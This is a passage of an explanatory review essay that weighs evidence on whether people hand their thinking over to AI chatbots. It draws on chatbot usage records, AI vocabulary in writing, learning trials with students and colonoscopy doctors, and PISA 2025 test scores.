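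Nobody outside the companies can re-analyse these conversations, because the companies publish only summaries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, instead paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations between December 2022 and February 2026. They sorted the conversations into categories close to OpenAI's. The share of "doing" stayed roughly stable except in Nigeria, where it rose. They also compared the first three active months of 449 of these people with their last three, typically 20 months later. "Doing" fell by 3.0 percentage points and "asking" by 10.6, while "expressing" rose by 13.7.

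This counts against the idea that people delegate an ever larger share of what they bring to a chatbot as they get used to it. But someone who goes from ten conversations a month to forty still delegates four times as many tasks if "doing" stays at 40 percent. The participants were also online odd-job workers, many of them students, so they were less likely than the general population to have office jobs.

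The rise in "expressing" may include some delegation. One of the researchers read 100 such conversations from each country, and nearly all also contained a request. A user in India, for example, described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable there. Someone who asks this may be delegating a more important judgement than someone who asks for a cover letter, but only the cover letter request counts as "doing".

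As people use agents more, chat records will also miss more of what they delegate. OpenAI's public data exclude business accounts and Codex, its programming agent. If a programmer stops asking ChatGPT for code and gives whole projects to Codex instead, her delegation will seem to fall.

### A search for lost judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, comes closest to looking for surrender itself in chat records. The researchers used software to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will give someone false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or a plan of action that goes against their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Disempowerment potential was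 higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

Some conversations with Claude look very much like surrender. In one group, users asked what to say to a romantic interest, seemed to send Claude's words with little or no change, and came back for the next line, for 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Other users treated Claude as an authority and wrote things like "you know better than me". Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

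Surrender could still be far more common than one conversation in 1,000, because Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as disempowering in itself. A student who copies a correct answer to an algebra problem wouldn't normally count. But the researchers usually couldn't observe what people believed or did after a conversation, so they mostly measured what it might lead to. Some people in the flagged conversations may have ignored Claude's advice.

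The trend is less certain than the rate. Moderate or severe potential seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. But the data come from conversations on which users chose to leave feedback, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a change in who leaves feedback could explain the increase. Users also gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. People who are surrendering their thinking may be quite satisfied, so a company that watched only its ratings could miss the problem.

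Both companies have a commercial interest in these results, which probably affects how they describe the data more than how they count it. OpenAI takes the popularity of "asking" as a sign that people value ChatGPT as an adviser, and says the chatbot "helps improve judgment", but classifying messages can't show that anyone's judgement improved. Commercial bias is less of a concern with the disempowerment study because its results reflect badly on Anthropic's product, though outsiders can't check how the software rated the conversations.

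### Chatbots' favourite words

AI leaves traces in writing because chatbots overuse certain words, such as "delve." In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Dmitry Kobak and colleagues used more than 15 million abstracts of biomedical papers to work out how common each word would have been in 2024 if earlier trends had continued. If a word should have appeared in 2 abstracts out of 100 but appeared in 7, AI probably helped write at least 5 of them. By combining many such words, they estimated that AI was used on at least 13.5 percent of the year's abstracts.

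Weixin Liang and colleagues found similar traces of AI writing outside science in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025). They estimated that by late 2024, AI had produced or heavily edited about 18 percent of the text in consumers' complaints about financial companies, up to 24 percent in corporate press releases and nearly 14 percent in United Nations press releases.

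These figures estimate the share of writing done with AI, not how carefully anyone read the result. They include a scientist who writes an abstract in her second language, has a chatbot correct the English and checks every change, but not a colleague who accepts a chatbot's interpretation of his results and writes it up in his own words.

The same vocabulary has turned up in speech. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed about 740,000 hours of academic talks and podcasts for *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*. They found an abrupt increase in the use of words such as "delve", "swift" and "meticulous" after ChatGPT came out. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with AI's help. In spontaneous conversation, speakers are more likely to have picked the words up from a chatbot or from people who use one. People have always borrowed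 words from others, and they can do so without accepting the others' conclusions.

Writing can also become more alike even when people still think for themselves. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, and some of them could get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories from this group somewhat higher, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

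Individual words are becoming less reliable signs of AI use. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found in 2025 that "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts soon after people began pointing it out as a mark of AI, while less conspicuous words that AI often uses, such as "significant", kept spreading. Authors may have started to read AI's output more carefully, or they may just have learned to delete "delve".

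## Whether people do worse once the AI is removed

Surveys, chat records and published text can show that people rely on AI, but not what they could do without it. To find that out, researchers have to test people without the AI. Someone who then does worse than people who never had AI may have missed the practice needed to learn the skill, or may have learned it and lost it through disuse. She may also still have the skill but be making less effort, because working alone feels slow after getting instant answers.

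Many people worry most about losing skills they already have. This is harder to show than reduced effort or missed learning, because researchers need to know how well each person did before using AI. Reduced effort should fade after a day or two, or when money depends on the answer, but a skill that someone never learned won't appear by itself. Most trials have tested people soon after they practised or studied something, so the results mainly measure missed learning.

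### A thousand students in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 high school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes at a large school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took a closed-book test without help. Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, which was GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, or GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold answers.

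Students with GPT Base got marks 48 percent higher in practice and 17 percent lower in the test than students who had no AI. These percentages are relative, so if the students without AI had averaged 50 out of 100 in the test, the GPT Base students would have averaged 41.5. GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 127 percent, and its users did about as well in the test as students without AI.

GPT Tutor therefore more than doubled practice marks but didn't clearly improve what students could do alone. A teacher who looked only at the practice work would have thought both AI groups were far ahead. Students with GPT Base also misjudged their progress, since they didn't think they had learned less.

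GPT Base gave answers and GPT Tutor gave hints, but the two tools also differed in accuracy. GPT Tutor's instructions included the solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT Base had neither and was right only about half the time, so some of the harm may have come from bad explanations rather than from being given answers. A current model would rarely get such problems wrong, though that might make students more tempted to copy its answers. The tests also came straight after practice, so the study didn't measure how long the harm lasted.

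*Faster Completion, Less Learning* reports that supervised scores on word problems fell. This would fit the same explanation, that students learn less when a chatbot does their practice for them.

### Ten minutes with GPT-5

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults, who spent about 15 minutes on fraction problems or reading questions. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which had been given the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting it right.

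| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could reach three by asking it for answers. The exclusions removed 26 percent of the group without AI and only 3 percent of the group with it, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers used a short pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

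Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of motivation, independent of ability, but people also have a reason to skip problems they can't do. Skipping also doesn't explain the whole gap between the groups. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79 percent of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83 percent for those who hadn't. The people without AI may have been better practised, since they had just worked through 11 fraction problems and the software had shown them the solution whenever they went wrong.

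How people used the assistant seemed to affect how well they did without it. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the people who had the assistant said they mainly used it to get answers, and this group later solved 65 percent of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who never had AI.

However, the 37 people who had the assistant but said they didn't use it solved 89 percent of the problems, 12 points more than people who never had it. Nearly all had sent it few messages or none, so it is very unlikely to have improved their scores. They were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, and three easy pretest problems were too few to show the difference. The people who asked for answers may also have been weaker or less interested from the start.

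The same problem affects a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. This would affect how hard people try, and it could wear off by the next morning. They tested people only once, immediately, so nobody knows whether it does. Paying people for correct answers on a second test a day later would help show whether they do worse because they lost interest or because they missed practice.

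### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a code library they had never used. Those with an AI assistant weren't reliably faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. According to Fan, the researchers analyzed screen recordings and found that people who engaged with the AI's output tended to learn more than people who delegated the work, but again people had chosen how to use the AI.

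These programmers could already code, and nothing in the trial suggests that they lost that ability, but they learned less about one library. That may be acceptable for someone who will use the library once, but someone who has to maintain the code will need to understand it.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose style of practice suggested reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern didn't appear among users on team lists for two elite contests. That exception doesn't show that strong programmers can rely on AI safely, because the contests test people without AI, and programmers who had let it replace their practice may never have qualified.

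### Essays and brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, received more press attention than any of these trials. The researchers split 54 people into three groups, which wrote essays over three sessions using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, and recorded their brains' electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain vary together. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

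Someone who isn't composing sentences has less to do, so weaker connectivity during the task isn't a sign of damage. A person using a calculator would probably also show less brain activity than one doing long division. The failure to quote is more interesting because it suggests many people had barely taken in text they handed in as their own. But people remember what they write better than what they read, so even someone who read ChatGPT's draft carefully might struggle to quote it.

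Only the fourth session tested what happened when people lost the AI, and 18 people came back for it. Nine of them had used ChatGPT before and now wrote unaided. Their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people who had always written unaided, but the always-unaided group had already written three essays that way, so practice could explain the difference. In a published comment, Milan Stankovic and colleagues also criticized the sample size, the analysis of the recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results. Because only nine people switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided, the study provides almost no evidence about whether AI weakens people's ability to write.

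### Trials in which students learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite of the Turkish trial. Undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it under supervision, with or without AI, then took a test without AI. Fan reports that there were 211 participants and that those who had AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to ahead of about 61 percent of it. A smaller gain remained a week later.

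Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, which may explain why the results differ. In Turkey, students learned the method by working through the problems, so a chatbot that solved the problems for them took away their chance to learn it. At Middlebury, students could learn about the topic by reading, and AI gave them more time to read. The gains faded for students who had AI write for them and lasted for those who used it as a tutor, though the students chose for themselves how to use it.

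A week is still a short time, but Fan also cites André Barcaui's 2025 trial with 120 students, which gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

Trials of AI tutors have produced results ranging from large gains to clear losses. In "Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone..." (June 2026), Google DeepMind reported a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics after eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor. That was more than a year of typical progress, and stronger students gained most. Google makes the tutor, so an independent replication would be valuable.

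*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors checked messages drafted by an AI before students saw them, and approved most without changes. The students did at least as well as those taught by human tutors alone. This shows that AI can do some of a tutor's work, but the trial didn't measure learning over a longer period.

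*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a much longer trial, over two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in mathematics were assigned to practise on Khan Academy, an online learning site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The tutor gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average student ahead of about 53 percent of the class.

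The AI may have contributed nothing to these gains. Oreopoulos and Low point out that practice on Khan Academy without AI produces similar ones. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student didn't use it on two out of three practice days, and wrote to it in only 17 percent of exercise sessions that included a mistake. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way".

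Another trial, "The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring..." (October 2026), by a different Liu and colleagues, covered 30 instructors at an American university. When the researchers compared sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Final grades can combine exams with coursework done at home, so they measure unaided performance less directly than a supervised test does. But if students had used AI to improve their coursework, that should have raised their grades.

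### Answers, hints and teachers

The most likely reason the results differ is whether the AI gives answers. The Turkish trial is the best evidence for this because the researchers, not the students, decided who got which tool. Evidence from how people chose to use AI supports the same explanation but is weaker. In practice, much depends on how often people use AI to get answers rather than to support their own reasoning. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of college students in science and engineering in which 54 percent used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 percent used it as a shortcut to answers.

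Hints don't help students who ignore them, as the Tennessee students mostly did, or students who can't act on them. In a semester-long trial that Fan describes, students who got specific directions for improving their work had about three times the odds of revising it as students who got only prompts to reflect. An AI can also comment on what a person has already done. In another trial Fan describes, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation, though this skill is very different from algebra.

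Supervision alone doesn't prevent harm. The Turkish students were in class with a teacher and still did worse after using GPT Base. A teacher can stop students from pasting in every problem, but only if she notices and the lesson gives her a reason to object. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions, which may have helped, but the tool was also designed for teaching. None of these trials varied the supervision while keeping the tool the same, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the teachers.

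Prior skill may increase how much people learn from using AI but reduce how much AI improves their performance. In Sierra Leone, the strongest students learned the most, perhaps because they knew enough to ask useful questions and follow the replies. But beginners often improve the most while using AI, because they make more mistakes that it can prevent. Beginners can therefore seem to be catching up while learning less than anyone else.

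### Doctors who already had the skill

Studies of experienced doctors provide better evidence on lost skill than studies of students, who are still learning. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious tissue on the screen as the doctor works.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI software, it was on for some days and off for others. On the days without it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent in the three months before the centres introduced it. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6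 to 10.5).

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI software, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often doctors in Poland found an adenoma and how often doctors in Norway found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
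|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors found fewer adenomas even with the software than they had before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors' own searching got worse and the software only partly made up for it. But anything else that lowered detection both with and without the software, such as different patients or a heavier workload, would produce the same pattern. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, because Poland had paused its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The fall in detection remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for how tired or hurried the doctors were.

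The fall was also very uneven. If the doctors had kept up their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients on the days without AI. Five women doctors account for about 26 of those patients. Their rate fell from an unusually high 37.5 percent to 22.4 percent, so part of the change may have been a return to normal. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, at nearly the same rate per colonoscopy as before.

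Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. An expert in clinical AI made this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, and suggested that the doctors might only have changed their habits. A doctor used to AI highlighting possible growths may watch the screen less closely, and could start watching closely again once the AI is permanently removed.

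The Norwegian results fit that idea, since neither group got detectably worse after it stopped using the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop in Poland lasted only while doctors were switching between working with and without AI. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than before, so they may never have relied on it. Their results are also compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the one in Poland.

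In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), doctors at another hospital worked both with and without the software, which was installed in half the examination rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms didn't decline, but doctors tend to improve over three years, which could have hidden a small loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies the Polish study as the only direct evidence that AI has deskilled doctors. No study has yet shown a lasting loss of skill among experienced professionals, though it remains possible.

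### Whether anyone examined the answers

Hardly any of these trials recorded whether people examined what the AI told them, so they can't show that surrender caused the harm. A student who reads every line of a worked solution, understands it and agrees with it hasn't surrendered her thinking, but she can still learn less than someone who struggled to produce one, because she missed the practice.

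In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the assistant had the right solutions, so there were no wrong answers for people to catch. The Turkish trial comes closer to a planted-error test, because GPT Base made many mistakes. Students using it did worse on practice problems that it tended to get wrong, which suggests that some copied its answers. But they were still learning the material, and many may not have been able to recognize a mistake even if they had looked.

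Colonoscopy may offer a better way to find out, because researchers can record where a doctor looks. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on. Nobody tracked the Polish doctors' eyes. Tracking them on days without AI could show whether doctors who had got used to it searched less of the screen, or searched as thoroughly but failed to recognize what they saw.

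## What international test scores can and cannot show

Trials show what AI does to a few hundred or a few thousand people over minutes or months. PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, measures what 15-year-olds can do without help. The OECD, an organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has run it since 2000. In 2025, more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the test at school, under supervision. Students don't revise for it, and it doesn't count towards their grades.

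The OECD published the results on 8 September 2026. Average scores in reading and mathematics were the lowest it had ever recorded, and students who used AI for schoolwork tended to score lower than those who didn't. The OECD warned that this link may reflect who uses AI and how. A Fortune article, *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026), quotes that warning but also wrongly reports the OECD as finding that AI "has led to a decline in multiple student skills".

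### Scores before and after ChatGPT

The table gives average scores and changes for OECD countries. The changes since 2022 come from the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. In the companion guide *PISA 2025*, Schleicher (2026), the OECD's education director, reports that scores fell over the whole decade by 28 points in reading, 22 in mathematics and 7 in science. Subtracting the changes since 2022 from these totals gives the falls up to 2022.

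| Subject | Average score, 2025 | Change, 2015–2022 | Change, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 461 | −14 | −14 |
| Mathematics | 463 | −13 | −9 |
| Science | 482 | −4 | −3 |

The latest change in science is small enough to be due to chance. A 15-year-old typically gains about 20 points in a year, so the latest fall in reading equals roughly eight months of learning. But the OECD warns against mechanically converting points into time, because its estimates of a year's gain range from 7 points for mathematics in Serbia to 34 for reading in Scotland.

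ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, after nearly all the students in that year's round had taken the test. So half of the decade's fall in reading and more than half of the fall in mathematics had already happened. Science scores had peaked in 2009 and reading scores in 2012, while mathematics scores held fairly steady until 2018.

Reading scores fell faster after 2022, by nearly 5 points a year compared with 2 a year over the previous seven years. AI could have contributed. But the students tested in 2025 were about 13 when ChatGPT came out, and some of their difficulties may have started before then. Schleicher compares PISA with PIRLS, a reading test for children of about nine or ten, and reports that earlier falls in PIRLS foreshadowed most of the falls in PISA. The comparison uses PIRLS results only up to 2021, so it suggests that reading was already getting worse in primary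 schools before ChatGPT, although the 2025 students were about 12 that year and too old to have taken the test.

The kinds of question students got wrong also complicate the case against AI. Between 2018 and 2022, before they had chatbots, students lost the most ground on questions that ask them to evaluate a text or weigh several sources. Those are the questions where you might expect the largest losses if students were letting chatbots do their thinking. According to the OECD, the fall over the whole period to 2025 was more even across types of question, although long texts remained a particular problem. After 2022, then, students must have lost ground on simpler questions relative to harder ones.

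### What students said about using AI

PISA first asked students about AI in 2025. They reported how often they used chatbots for four kinds of schoolwork: summarizing a text they had to read, doing preliminary research on a new topic, drafting text for a writing assignment, and "to help me learn". The possible answers were never or almost never, once or twice a year, once or twice a month, once or twice a week, and almost every day. In OECD countries, 14 percent of students said they never or almost never used AI for any of these purposes, and 46 percent said they used it at least weekly to help them learn.

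The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* compares these answers with science scores, adjusting for students' socio-economic status. The largest reported gap is for drafting. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) gives adjusted averages of 509 for students who never drafted with AI and 481 for those who did so almost every day. That 28-point gap is more than a typical year's learning. For summarizing, research and drafting in general, Schleicher says non-users scored around 20 points higher.

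Students who used AI once or twice a week did about as well as non-users only when the purpose was "to help me learn". Students who used it almost every day for that purpose scored lower than non-users, as did those who used it twice a month or less. For summarizing and research, non-users tended to do best, followed by students who used AI between once a month and twice a week, and then by near-daily users and those who used it only once or twice a year.

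The low science scores of the least frequent users are hard to blame on AI, because asking a chatbot for two summaries a year could hardly set anyone back. These students must differ in some other way from those who answered "never", and such differences could also explain part of the gap for near-daily users.

The changes in science scores are also too small to fit a simple causal explanation. Suppose half of all students used AI for one of these tasks, and each scored 20 points lower because of it. Hardly any students had a chatbot in 2022, so the average should have fallen by about 10 points by 2025, but it fell by 3. Other things, such as recovery from the pandemic, may have pushed scores up, but without such a boost AI can't have caused the whole gap. Reading scores fell most, and the OECD's chapter doesn't compare them with AI use. More results from the 2025 round are due in April and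 May 2027, according to an OECD press release (2026).

### Who turns to AI

As in the smaller studies of students, those who were already struggling may have turned to AI more, a possibility Schleicher raises. Adjusting for socio-economic status doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't account for how well a student was doing before she had AI. Frequent users tend to come from more advantaged families, which would normally raise their scores, so family background can't explain why they do worse. They don't seem uninterested in learning either, since near-daily users reported more curiosity than other users, though students who choose the top answer to one question may be more inclined to choose it for others.

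One pattern looks more like an effect of AI. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores in OECD countries fell by 20 points among the most advantaged students but only 4 among the most disadvantaged. The gap between the two groups was 88 points in 2018 and 77 in 2025, so it must have widened slightly before 2022 and then narrowed sharply as chatbots arrived.

But AI use doesn't differ enough between the groups to produce that result by itself. If each user lost 20 points, a 16-point difference would require the share of students using AI to be 80 percentage points higher among the advantaged. That is implausible when 86 percent of all students use AI for at least some schoolwork. Advantaged students might lose more because they use AI more often or in more harmful ways, but the published results don't show whether they do.

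### Countries where students use AI most

Countries with more AI use tend to have lower science scores, but differences in use account for only 16 percent of the variation in average scores. The OECD suggests that the causation may be reversed, with countries that had weaker results adopting AI faster to catch up. Within countries, the pattern varies. Students who drafted with AI at least weekly scored 36 points lower in New Zealand and 29 lower in Canada, but 24 higher in Thailand and 21 higher in Macao.

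Changes over time are more informative, because chatbot use was close to zero everywhere in the previous round. Schleicher lists nine places with comparable earlier scores where more than 40 percent of students draft with AI at least weekly: Macao, Thailand, the Philippines, the tested regions of Ukraine, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Singapore, Mongolia and the United Arab Emirates. The table shows the simple average of their score changes since 2022, beside the OECD average and two high-scoring countries where students use AI less.

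| | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine places with heavy AI use | +4 | +3 | +13 |
| OECD average | −14 | −9 | −3 |
| Japan | −13 | −10 | −9 |
| Estonia | −12 | −2 | +1 |

This doesn't mean that AI raised scores. Several of the nine started with low scores and may have been improving their schools, and their scores might have risen more without AI. Changes in reading scores also varied within the group, from a rise of 20 points in the Philippines to a fall of 8 in Singapore. But if AI use were the main reason for the worldwide decline, it would be strange for the heaviest users to have largely avoided it while reading scores in Japan and Estonia fell almost as much as the OECD average.

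### Other reasons for the decline

The OECD's long list of possible reasons for the fall in reading scores doesn't include chatbots. Teenagers were reading less for pleasure well before 2022. Teachers spent 16 percent of class time keeping order in 2024, up from 13 percent in 2018. The share of fourth-graders who missed school at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7 percent in 2019 to 14.8 percent in 2023.

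The pandemic probably lowered scores somewhat too, but the length of school closures doesn't predict how much reading fell. Sweden had no closures during the peak months of 2020, and its reading score fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks, and its score didn't change significantly.

Screens are a popular explanation, and Reuters blamed a "surge in screen time" in the headline of its report *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (Thomas, 2026). The recent figures are mixed. More students now spend over an hour a day on social media, but according to the OECD, students' total leisure time on devices outside school fell between 2022 and 2025. Screens could still have done harm over a longer period, or through what students now do on them.

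Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, also points to staff shortages. Head teachers reported more of a shortage of teachers in 2025 than in 2018, but less than in 2022, so shortages don't easily explain why reading fell faster in the last three years.

Students may also be trying less hard. They reported making less effort in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022, and their scores dropped most in the later parts of the reading test. The share of fast, wrong answers nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9 percent. A student who rushes to an answer hasn't examined it, much like someone who copies one from a chatbot, but students have no chatbot during the PISA test. Using AI at home might encourage rushing, but so might scrolling through social media or not caring about a test that doesn't count.

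### From frequency of use to surrender

Even if AI had caused the whole gap in scores, the gap wouldn't show that students had surrendered their thinking. PISA's questions, like the companies' usage figures, cover how often people use chatbots but not whether they examine the answers.

Schleicher writes that most students "do carry out checks" on information, because 83 percent agreed that information from one source should be checked against other reliable sources. That is a belief about what people should do, not a report of what students do, and few teenagers would disagree with it in an official survey.

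About six in ten students said their lessons had included judging the quality of AI-generated information. Those who had these lessons and used AI at least weekly to help them learn scored slightly higher than non-users and occasional users. But advantaged students get more of these lessons, and once the OECD accounted for students' and schools' socio-economic profile, it found no overall link between the lessons and science scores. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that teaching students to check AI protects their learning.

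Cognitive surrender might show up more directly in homework time. Students reported spending about 1.4 hours a day on homework in 2025, 11 percent less than in 2022. That fits the American and Chinese records, which show students finishing homework faster, but teachers may also have assigned less, and a single average can't separate the two effects.

### Comparisons that would say more

Researchers could compare schools or regions within the same country. If AI lowered scores, they should have dropped furthest below their earlier trend where students adopted it most. National changes in curriculum or exams would affect all of these schools and regions, so they couldn't easily explain the difference. Weaker schools might adopt AI faster, so researchers would need to look at the earlier trend as well as the latest score.

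A second comparison would separate skills by whether AI can do the homework that builds them, as was done with word problems and graph problems in the mathematics logs. For example, a chatbot can write up an experiment but can't set up the equipment. If AI use is holding students back, they should struggle mainly with explaining results, while absence or bad behaviour in class should affect practical work too. PISA 2025 included a new test of computational problem solving, in which students build programs and models on screen, but there are no earlier scores for comparison.

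The most useful step would be to test the same students more than once. PISA draws a new sample each time, so it can't show whether any individual student got worse. In countries with national tests in primary school, researchers could link students' PISA results to their marks from before ChatGPT existed, and then compare students who had equal marks at 11 but used AI very differently at 15. Strömberg and colleagues followed students this way in one Chinese county, but nobody has done it for a whole country with PISA scores.

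Even linked scores would measure learning, not cognitive surrender. Most students take PISA on a computer, so a future round could measure surrender by giving a random half of them a planted-error test.
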